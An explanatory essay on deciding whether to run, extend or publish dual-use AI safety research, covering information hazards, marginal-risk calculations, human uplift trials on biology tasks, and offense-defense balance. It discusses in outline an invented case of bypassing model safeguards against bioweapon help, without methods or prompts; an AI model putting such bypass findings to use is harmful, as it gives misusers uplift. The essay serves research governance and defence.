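# Dual-use information in AI safety research: deciding whether to run, extend or publish a study

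## What dual-use information is and what choices a researcher has

Dual-use information is knowledge that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, produce a good deal of it. For example, a team might test whether an AI model helps people with a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer systems, and find that it does when the user goes about it in a certain way. The model's developer needs that result to fix the model, and other developers need it to check their own, but someone who wants to break into computer systems could use it too. The team must decide whether to publish, how much to publish, and whether to run the follow-up experiment that would show how much the model can help.

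### The basic terms

People use the phrase "dual use" in two ways. Export law applies it to items with both civilian and military applications, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) explain in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. Scientists who argue about risky research usually apply it to work that could bring both large benefits and large harms, whether or not an army is involved. Taken loosely, the second meaning would cover almost everything, even kitchen knives, though nobody blames their manufacturers for knife crime. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore suggest keeping the term for technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence.

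A misuser is a person, group or state that would use the information to cause harm. Misusers differ a lot in what they can do with it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that even with perfect knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon, only something like a state could do it, while a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, a definition that goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). False information also does harm, but the remedy is to correct it, which is impossible with a recipe that works. *Information Hazards* catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people and leaves open how those harms compare with the benefits, so calling a finding an information hazard doesn't determine whether to publish it.

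Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. Four of his six forms matter for research decisions, and a bakery with a jealous rival can illustrate all four.

- A data hazard lies in specific details. If the rival gets hold of the bakery's written recipe, with the weights and oven times, the rival can bake the same loaf.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. The rival hears that the bakery has made a loaf that stays fresh for a week. A good baker who knows that it can be done may work out the rest.
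- An attention hazard arises when somebody points at information that was public all along. The recipe sits in an old cookbook that every library owns, and then a newspaper columnist praises page 212.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. The rival never sees a recipe, but watches how the bakery organises its night shift and does the same.

The AI team's result could carry all four. The exact prompts are data. The bare finding that the model helps is an idea. The team's choice of this task out of hundreds draws attention to it, because it shows readers that experts consider the task promising. A testing set-up that tries many approaches and keeps the ones that work is a template for anyone with a worse goal.

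Bostrom argues that discussing information can do harm even when it is already public, because a person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and has to search for the good ones. Defenders who openly discuss their worst weaknesses do part of that search for him. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, and Japan took this as a sign that such weapons were worth having. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. It is hard to establish what motivated such secretive organisations, but the mechanism described in both cases is unsurprising.

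Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to information. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Where the decisions fall

A research team makes at least five decisions during a study. The first is which question to study, and the team can pick one whose answer would help defenders more than anyone else. The second is whether to run the experiment. If the first result is alarming, somebody will want to extend it to a stronger model, a harder task or a more reliable method. Whether to do so is a third decision, though a team in the middle of a project may not notice that it is making one. The fourth is which details readers need in the write-up. The fifth is whether to release code, data or models, which is separate from publishing the paper because people can run a program without understanding the paper.

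Early decisions matter more because researchers have less control later. Once information is out, nobody can take it back. Even if a journal retracts a paper, its readers still know what they read. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) extends this worry to AI systems that do science themselves, which could generate new knowledge so fast that the spread of dangerous information might become irreversible.

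Withholding a result also gives weaker protection than never producing it. Bostrom gives the example of a country that develops a new weapon, which the enemy soon acquires through spies or some other leak: "When hostilities erupt, we battle our own inventions." Information leaks more readily from universities than from defence ministries, usually without espionage. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, recommended reviewing experiments at the planning stage because biologists may have shared much of a paper's content with colleagues and conference audiences before they submit it.

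The bird flu dispute of 2011 followed a similar course. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta how his group had pushed the H5N1 virus towards being contagious in mammals. H5N1 is often lethal in people but does not spread reliably between them. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the work only after his talk. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the publishing restrictions lasted a few months and ended once the scientists had revised the original article.

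Early decisions are difficult because researchers know least at the beginning. In 2001 an Australian group that wanted to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice, a result it had not been looking for. This worried many people because mousepox is related to smallpox. Other scientists at the same institution thought the group could have predicted the outcome and should never have tried the experiment. Lewis and colleagues, who favour early decisions, concede that in many cases nobody could have foreseen the hazard.

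This makes the decision to extend a study more important than it looks, since the team has seen one result but has not yet gone further. In the life sciences, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now requires federally funded researchers to keep checking their work as it proceeds. If the work may have become "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, they must halt immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

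Researchers have many choices between publishing everything and never starting. Roughly from the most open to the most closed, the team could:

- publish the full result, with code and data;
- publish in steps and watch for harm between them (staged release);
- tell those who can fix the weakness before telling the public (coordinated disclosure);
- publish the finding but leave out the details that would help a misuser most;
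- give the sensitive part only to people whom somebody has checked (controlled access);
- announce that the result exists and hold back the substance until defences are ready;
- tell the model's developer and publish nothing;
- keep the first result and decline to extend it;
- study a safer task in place of the dangerous one (a proxy);
- drop the question.

A team can combine several of these options. For instance, it could tell the developer first, publish a shortened paper three months later and never release the code.

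### Why safety research meets the problem so often

AI safety researchers run into dual-use information more than most computer scientists do because of what they are trying to show. To convince anyone that a model is unsafe, they usually have to make it do the unsafe thing, or part of it. Even a researcher who hopes to show that a model is safe has to attack it, and a half-hearted attack proves very little. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, with safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. When a serious attack succeeds, the researcher has evidence of a weakness and a working way to exploit it, often in the same file.

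*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how vulnerable AI search tools are to manipulation, is a typical case. The researchers acknowledge that manipulators could repurpose their method for identifying high-value targets. They published their measurements anyway, arguing that firms already sell this kind of manipulation and that defenders need the numbers to set priorities. They withheld the templates and tools that would have made manipulation easier. Their reasoning is sensible enough, though they were judging the safety of publishing their own work.

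Many researchers do less than this. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. In 57% of the papers, the researchers recognised that their work was dual-use, but only 15% of the papers reported a concrete countermeasure, or 33% counting general advice on defence. Of the 31 papers in which researchers recognised the problem, 48% reported no countermeasure and 77% reported no concrete one. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because in 43% of the papers the researchers did not release their code, and some may have withheld it for safety without saying so.

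### Origin in the life sciences

Biologists have debated these questions the longest. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they proposed a moratorium on some of the first genetic engineering. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States turned the discussion towards terrorism, and in 2004 the National Research Council published a report usually called the Fink report, after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink. The committee found that no national or international body had the authority or responsibility to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse before anyone ran it.

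The National Academies committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss such work before anyone carried it out or, failing that, published it in full detail. It preferred case-by-case judgment to a ban, starting with research institutions' existing biosafety committees. Even the most worrying experiments might have a use in public health, it reasoned, and forbidding them without an assessment could leave the country less able to detect a new threat or defend against it.

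The term "dual-use research of concern" grew out of this work. It is the policy name for life-science research whose results somebody could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Later US policy narrowed the term for practical purposes. According to Lewis and colleagues, the 2014 rules applied only to work that belonged to one of seven categories and also used an organism on a federal list. Such clear rules are easy to follow, but they can miss hazardous work. The policy of July 2026 replaced them. It dropped the list of organisms in favour of a judgment of risk, but kept seven outcomes that overlap heavily with the Fink committee's classes. It includes an information hazard among the serious consequences that can bring research within its scope. It does not cover purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, so a laboratory that only tests what an AI model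 knows about biology would mostly fall outside it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis tried to adapt the categories to AI by rewriting each of the seven for language models. The category about defeating immunity, for example, becomes one about AI-written text that detection tools can't keep up with. They conclude that powerful generative AI research in general counts as dual-use research of concern. This seems too broad to help the team with its result. The Fink committee's categories were useful because they picked out a few kinds of experiment from all of microbiology, and a category that covers most of a field can't do that.

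### The case for openness

Scientists normally presume that they should publish, and they have good reasons, the most familiar being replication. The National Academies committee noted that researchers who cut the methods out of their papers break the norm that others may challenge any experimental result. AI safety is already weak on replication. In a pilot survey of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The survey was small and had a single coder, and the true share could be as high as 28%, but even that would be low for a field whose claims are supposed to support decisions about dangerous systems.

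Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. In 2013 researchers identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antidote. This seemed responsible, but it also shut out many of the groups that might have developed one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than everyone thought.

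Publishing a result can also warn other researchers. The Australian government accepted publication of the mousepox result partly because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts credit the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, since it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Others still think it should never have been published.

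Restrictions can also drive people away from useful work. In 2004 the National Academies committee judged that vague rules about "sensitive" information would do more damage, by discouraging research on biological defence, than the occasional dangerous publication. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology made a related complaint about the 2026 policy, telling CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in doing such research safely rather than risk prohibiting it. Navaie has a different worry, that without a proper procedure laboratories could use an exception for hazardous information to hide whatever they like.

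These arguments call for different amounts of openness. A warning has to reach the public, but it can usually leave out the method. Replication requires the method, but only a few competent people need to see it. An outsider with access to the withheld material can check whether a laboratory is withholding it because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. Finding mistakes is harder to arrange in private, because nobody knows in advance who will spot them.

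## Measuring what a study adds to what is already known

The subject of a study is a poor guide to how much the study would help a misuser. He may learn nothing new from a paper on a frightening subject, and may find the step he was missing in a paper on a dull one. Yet people arguing about risky research often discuss only the subject. One person says that a study concerns pandemics, or attacks on hospital computers, and another replies that anyone can look such things up, but neither examines what the study itself adds.

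Under the marginal contribution test, researchers judge a study by what it adds to the baseline, which is what misusers could already do with existing papers, tools and AI models. They compare the insight the study gives people trying to prevent harm with the uplift it gives misusers, meaning how much it raises their chance of success or lowers their costs.

### The steps of the test

A research team starts by naming the misuser it has in mind. "Bad actors" is too vague, because the same page can be useless to a government laboratory that worked everything out years ago or a teenager who can't follow it, but very useful to an embittered graduate student. The team may have to repeat the test for different misusers.

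The team then describes what that person could do without the study, such as what the graduate student could manage this month with a library card, a search engine and a good AI model. Princeton CITP (2024), a university centre for technology policy, advised the US government that anyone assessing the biological risks of a language model should compare it with search engines and Wikipedia, and that developers should repeat the comparison as more capable models come out. The same advice applies to papers. An explanation that would once have saved a misuser a month of reading may now save ten minutes if a chatbot can give a similar one.

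Next, the team estimates how much the study would change the misuser's chance of success. It also identifies which defenders could act on the result and what they would do, and estimates how much less often attacks would succeed afterwards.

Finally, the team asks when someone else would have found the same thing, since most discoveries would have happened anyway, a little later. If another group would have published the mousepox result after a year, the Australian paper gave it to everyone, including misusers, a year earlier, and only that year's harm and benefit count. The period ends when the information would have reached misusers by another route, so a second group that found the result but kept it secret would not end it.

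The harm then comes from a multiplication:

added harm = chance of an attempt per year × change in chance of success × loss × years until independent discovery

The benefit comes from the same multiplication, with the fall in the attacker's chance of success in place of the rise.

### An invented example

All the numbers here are made up. Suppose a safety team has found a reliable way to bypass the safeguards that stop AI models from helping with a biological attack. The team guesses that there is a 2% chance each year that somebody attempts such an attack, and that an attempt currently has a 1% chance of success. Publishing the method would raise the chance of success to 1.5%. A successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and another team would probably publish the same method in 3 years.

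0.02 × 0.005 × 10,000 × 3 = 3

Publishing would cause an expected 3 deaths, averaged over many possible futures. In nearly all of these futures no attack succeeds during the three years, and in a very few the paper contributes to a disaster.

Other developers would also read the paper and fix their own safeguards, which would lower an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. Over the same 3 years, this would save 1.2 expected lives (0.02 × 0.002 × 10,000 × 3). The full paper would therefore cause a net loss of 1.8 expected lives.

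The team then finds that most of the uplift comes from the exact prompts. Without them, the paper would raise the chance of success by only 0.1 points, and the harm would fall to 0.6 lives. If developers can make their repairs from the general description, the shortened paper would still save 1.2 lives. That reverses the team's answer, because publishing would now save 0.6 lives on balance.

That holds only if the developers don't need the prompts. If leaving them out made the paper half as useful to defenders, the shortened version would save 0.6 lives and lead to 0.6 deaths, and the team would have no reason to publish it.

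The chance of an attempt, the size of the loss and the number of years appear on both sides of the comparison, so they affect how much is at stake but not which side is larger. A team that doesn't know how often people attempt such attacks can still compare a rise of 0.5 points with a fall of 0.2. This shortcut fails if publication changes the number of attempts, or if the paper helps with one kind of attack and protects against another.

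### A framework written for open models

The best-known method of this kind comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It assesses the risk a developer adds by releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and alter it. The paper calls this added risk "marginal risk" and measures it against what people already have, such as closed models or web search. The method's six steps come from threat modelling in computer security. They were designed for decisions about releasing models, so the right-hand column below adapts each one to a paper.

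| Step | For an open model | For a paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Name the misuse, the people who would attempt it and their resources | Add what a reader must already know to use the paper |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Ask how much of this harm occurs without open models | Ask what misusers can do with current papers, tools and models |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | List filters, laws and other protections | Add whether anyone can fix the weakness before publication |
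| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | Compare the open model with closed models and older technology | Compare the full paper with a shortened one and with none |
| 5. Judge how easily people can defend | Anticipate new defences, including ones that use AI | Ask what defenders could do with the paper, and how soon |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Include how fast models will improve | Add when someone else would find the result |

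Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two misuses and reached opposite conclusions. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged that open models added little risk, because attackers had already had such tools for years and defenders could use the models too, with better access to their own systems. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk, because open models let people with no editing skill make the images on ordinary devices, and nobody can recall the models once they are released. The first judgment dates from February 2024 and rests on an explicit assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone who wants to rely on it today should repeat the analysis.

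They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models add to the danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

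A team can cut a paragraph from a paper, but a developer who releases a model's weights releases the whole capability at once. Step 4 is therefore more useful for papers, because the team can estimate the uplift of each part separately. A paper also helps only people who understand it, while a model does some of the work for its user. That difference has shrunk now that someone who wants to misuse a paper can ask a model to explain it.

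Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, yet the benefit to defenders is usually the whole reason to publish a safety study. The framework also has no time limit, which makes sense for model weights that stay in circulation permanently but exaggerates the effect of a finding that someone else would have published within months. When applied to papers, it still covers only known risks, so it would have been little help to the mousepox researchers, who had no reason to list a vaccine-defeating virus as a threat.

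### Trials that measure uplift

The change in the chance of success is the hardest number to provide. Researchers have started to measure it for AI models the way doctors measure a drug's effect, by giving the model to some people and not to others.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory how much language models help novices beyond what the internet already offers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a benign virus and gave no technical instruction beyond safety training. All participants had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without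 the filters that normally screen out dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

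Other measurements suggested a modest benefit. At growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21. After pooling the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

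The difference was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did a single task, either with or without AI.

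AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The researchers' figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of them.

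The two results are compatible. A model can tell a novice what to do next without giving them steady hands or the experience to notice that their cells look unhealthy. The trials also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored separate answers, while Hong and colleagues required participants to succeed at all three long tasks. Neither trial sets an upper limit on how much today's models could help a novice, because these models are much more capable than those from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case.

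*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that trials like these should become standard. Most safety tests examine what a model produces when a researcher prompts it, and stop once something harmful appears. These tests don't measure whether a person could use the answer, or could have managed with a search engine instead. The researchers therefore recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

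They also want to reverse the usual statistical caution. Most behavioural science guards mainly against false alarms, but here a missed danger could be far worse. They would make each trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, which they illustrate with a fivefold increase. They would also require researchers who find no significant difference to show that any remaining effect is too small to matter. By that standard, the laboratory trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase for novices using the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence against a doubling.

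Earlier trials were weaker still. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of them without a reported sample size. Five included an uplift ratio, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial on drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon and 1.5 in a later trial of the same kind of task. Only the first result was statistically significant.

An uplift ratio cannot go straight into the formula for added harm, which uses the change in percentage points. If a model raises a misuser's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05%, the ratio is 5, but the change is only 0.04 points. A rise from 1% to 1.5% has a ratio of only 1.5 but adds over twelve times as much expected harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with shark attacks, which kill so few people that a 5% increase in those deaths would matter far less than a 5% increase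 in fatal heart attacks. The ratio becomes infinite when people have no chance of success without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model has made a new group of people dangerous, but a team would still need to estimate how dangerous they are.

### Why a trial of a model does not measure a paper

A team deciding whether to publish a paper can't simply apply these numbers to it. Participants in the AI groups had a model that answered their questions all day, whereas publishing a paper adds one document to a world that already has those models. The people who might use the paper also differ from the participants, and a novice may get nothing from a technical paper that would save six months for a trained person who wanted to misuse it.

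Trials of this kind also don't measure how often people would attempt an attack, because the participants have already agreed to do the tasks. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a stocked laboratory, so their trial left out the work of setting one up and acquiring materials, which a real misuser would have to do at some risk of arrest.

One result from Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the question. On a long virology task, they gave the human participants the published paper on which the task was based. This was the only one of the eight task sets on which AI did not help. People scored 58% without it and 53% with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers suspect that having the paper spared people the hard part, which was finding the right source. If so, a well-chosen paper can replace much of the help a model offers.

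This is only a hypothesis, since nobody in the trial attempted the task without the paper. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

A direct test of a paper's uplift would give every participant the internet and a good model, and give a random half the paper as well. The team could use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, but the test would still take months and expose dozens of strangers to an unpublished hazard. Few safety papers justify that, so most teams will have to estimate uplift, using the trials as a rough guide to plausible sizes. A team that claims its paper would make novices ten times more likely to succeed in a laboratory should explain why the paper would help so much more than the models of 2025 did.

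### When "it is already public" is a good argument

A paper adds nothing for a misuser who could already find everything in it. This is a common defence of publication, but people often use it when they mean only that the facts exist somewhere.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a similar defence among AI companies. As of October 2025, at least six companies had published safety policies that took competitors' models into account in judging risk. A company with such a policy might relax its safeguards once a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They point out that doing so would leave the danger unchanged only if misusers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both.

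A paper has to meet the same conditions. Suppose a 1987 thesis contains the dangerous facts in a language the misuser doesn't read, and a new paper explains them clearly in English. The facts were already public, but the misuser didn't know about them and couldn't easily have used them. Now the misuser may also combine them with something else.

Assembling scattered facts takes work, and often skill. Someone who doesn't know a field can't tell which few of its many papers matter, or which ones other researchers have quietly stopped believing. A literature review that supplies this information can provide uplift even if it contains no new facts. If Zhang and colleagues are right about their virology task, novices needed the most help with finding the source.

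Attention hazards change how many people try. In the invented example, the shortened paper saved 0.6 lives on balance. Suppose it also gave a few people the idea, raising the chance of an attempt from 2% to 2.5% a year. Before publication, the expected loss over three years was 6 lives. After publication, with the smaller uplift and the better defences, each attempt would succeed 0.9% of the time and the expected loss would be 6.75 lives, so publication would add 0.75 expected deaths. A rise to just over 2.2% would cancel the benefit.

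This calculation makes attention look like the deciding factor, and occasionally it may be, but researchers could use the same argument against almost any publication, because every warning draws attention to something. A team should ask whether its paper would tell misusers anything about where to look that they couldn't learn from recent news. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that showing that AI lets novices perform like experts posed an attention hazard. They published aggregate results without operational detail, arguing that concealment would leave policymakers ignorant of a fast-changing risk. Their case is strong because AI companies had already announced that their models might help people make biological weapons, so the most likely misusers had probably heard of the danger.

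### Small additions and a rising baseline

The test can also understate cumulative risk, because each publication becomes part of the baseline for the next. A long series of studies could make an attack much easier while every team truthfully reports that its own study added very little.

Suppose twenty teams each publish a paper that raises the chance of success in the invented example by 0.1 percentage points. Each team calculates that its paper adds 0.6 expected deaths over three years and calls the harm negligible. Together, the papers raise the chance of success from 1% to 3%, adding 12 expected deaths over the same period.

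A few papers raise the same worry about AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. With the second comparison, every new model can look safe while the total danger grows to an unacceptable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers choose different baselines, which makes this growth harder to notice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls marginal risk a potential slippery slope and objects to comparing a new model with every model in circulation, because some of them lack adequate safeguards.

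*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can shrink its marginal risk without slowing down, by taking smaller steps. Competition makes this worse. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%, even though no company has done anything that looks reckless.

Researchers can divide their work in the same way. The full paper in the invented example raised the chance of success by 0.5 points, and the team could publish it as five papers of 0.1 points each. Under a rule that permits any harm below, say, one death, all five papers would pass. If the team instead weighs harm against benefit, each paper fails as the whole paper did, because it would cause 0.6 deaths and prevent about 0.24, a fifth of the original benefit. The objection therefore applies mostly to thresholds for "negligible" harm, which a team can avoid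 using.

Even a team that weighs both sides can miss a risk, because two papers may be harmless apart and dangerous together. The first team to publish sees no uplift, while the second should see all of it if it knows about the first paper. If both papers appear in the same week, neither team sees any. A team should therefore count the chance that somebody else will publish a paper that makes its own dangerous. Uplift can also grow as tools improve. A method that no misuser could carry out when it was published may become practical a year later, when a better model can carry it out for them.

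The term for independent discovery can also mislead. Suppose two teams have the same result. Each expects the other to publish next month, so it sets the number of years close to zero and concludes that publishing does no harm. Both then publish, as each predicted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that AI companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Williams and colleagues compare this situation to that of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. A research team should count a rival's publication as inevitable only if the team couldn't prevent it by staying silent itself, which it could often find out by telephoning the rival.

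A good reply to the wider complaint about rising baselines is that a single team can't unpublish the literature. If misusers already have a method, withholding a paper that repeats it protects nobody and deprives defenders of whatever else the paper contains. The present state of the world is the right comparison for a decision about one paper. Baselines can also fall, because defenders repair weaknesses and old methods stop working.

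A funder, a journal or a government can track the total risk that studies add by fixing a date, such as the end of 2022, and asking every few years how much easier a given attack has become since then. If it is three times easier, the field may need to stop a line of research even though each paper was acceptable on its own. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that AI companies specify which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Individual researchers could at least add a paragraph comparing their results with both what was known at the fixed date and what is known now.

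### Working with guesses

The other objection is that nobody knows the inputs. The 2% and the 1.5% in the example are invented, and a real team's guesses might not be much better. For example, before the results of the laboratory trial were in, Hong and colleagues surveyed subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters had put the baseline at nearly twice its true level and expected a large effect, but the trial detected none.

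Teams can do better than guess at some of the inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that estimates the risk without AI before adding AI to the scenario. Modelers start from how often similar events have happened, check the scenario against case histories and incident reports, and have at least one specialist review all of it. This works better for computer crime, which happens every day, than for biological attacks, which are rare.

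Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute estimates. Williams and colleagues note that the absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to quantify because such events are rare and there is little evidence, but people can sometimes make a meaningful comparison even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. In the invented example, if the true loss were 10 million lives instead of 10,000, every figure would be a thousand times larger, but the full paper would still do net harm and the shortened one net good. The larger loss should make the team more careful, because a mistake about whether the harm outweighs the benefit would lead to thousands of deaths.

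The inputs that do matter are better given as ranges, because a single number would leave out the uncertainty. Suppose that a team had nothing better than the laboratory trial and applied the trial's estimate to the 1% baseline in the example. (It shouldn't, for the reasons above, but there is little better evidence.) The central figure of 1.4 would imply an added harm of roughly 2.5 lives, but the plausible range would run from 1.6 lives saved to 9.7 lost. With a defensive benefit of 1.2 lives, the team can't tell from this whether it should publish.

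A team that writes down no numbers still has to decide, and will rely on the same guesses without being able to check them. With written estimates, a colleague can point out which one looks wrong, and the team can see where more information would help. In the example, the shortened paper does better than the full one whatever the attempt rate, the loss or the delay, provided that defenders can manage without the prompts. The team could ask a few defenders whether they can.

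## Whether publication helps defenders or attackers more

In the invented example, publishing helped only because other developers read the paper and repaired their safeguards. Some weaknesses can't be repaired, or take ten years to repair, and a paper about one of these mostly informs people who want to exploit it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. Scholars of international relations had long asked whether weapons such as the machine gun favour attack or defence, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same about a piece of knowledge.

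They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing for those benefits.

### What attackers gain

Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, or one capable attacker might inform the rest if they share freely. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers when judging whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who could do the research themselves, but many smaller groups with similar aims do not.

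Another research group might publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The formula for added harm accounts for the possibility by counting only the years until someone else finds the result. The formula suits a single team's decision, but a laboratory or conference writing a rule for many papers would do better to ask Shevlane and Dafoe's question.

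A paper helps attackers only if they can use it. Some will never see it or won't understand it. It may contain everything an attack requires, or only a small part that is useless without money and further knowledge. Research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, they may learn how to avoid a detection system by studying its design.

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what the team releases. A deep insight matters most to very capable people who had come close to finding it themselves. Code matters most to less skilled people, because an expert could have written it from the paper. A trained model's weights help people who can't afford to train one. A team that knows what kind of misuser it is worried about can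 use this to decide what to leave out. AI models that help people apply a paper have probably widened the zone since 2020.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already know what a paper reports. A warning is redundant if the technology has one obvious misuse, but it can be valuable if it identifies one hidden weakness among many. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so when they are the defenders, they may well have had the insight first.

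Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if somebody can act on the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, and whether a good solution exists. A small change may be enough to remove the weakness, or it may lie in the basic design. Defenders can stop some attacks just by noticing them, but other attacks would overwhelm them even with advance warning. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because instructions for enriching uranium help a country build a bomb but don't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

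Defenders then have to apply the fix wherever the weakness exists. The owner of a website can do this alone by changing the site's code, but it is much harder with locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a flaw that let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out its master key. The only complete fix he knew of was to give up master keys, which are useful, and people would have had to change locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In his own field, people normally publish such flaws, and the fix usually costs much less.

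### Three kinds of weakness

The table applies these factors to three weaknesses a researcher might find. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss software and biology, and the last column extends their reasoning to an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download.

| | Software bug | Biological vulnerability | Weakness in an open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have known anyway? | Often, because bugs are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Less often, because finding it may take a specialist laboratory | Often, because anyone can test a private copy |
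| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once someone has written a working tool | Only with laboratory skills and materials | Easily, if it takes only a computer and some text |
| Can defenders find a fix? | Usually within weeks | Perhaps after years, perhaps never: HIV still has no vaccine | The developer can train a better version |
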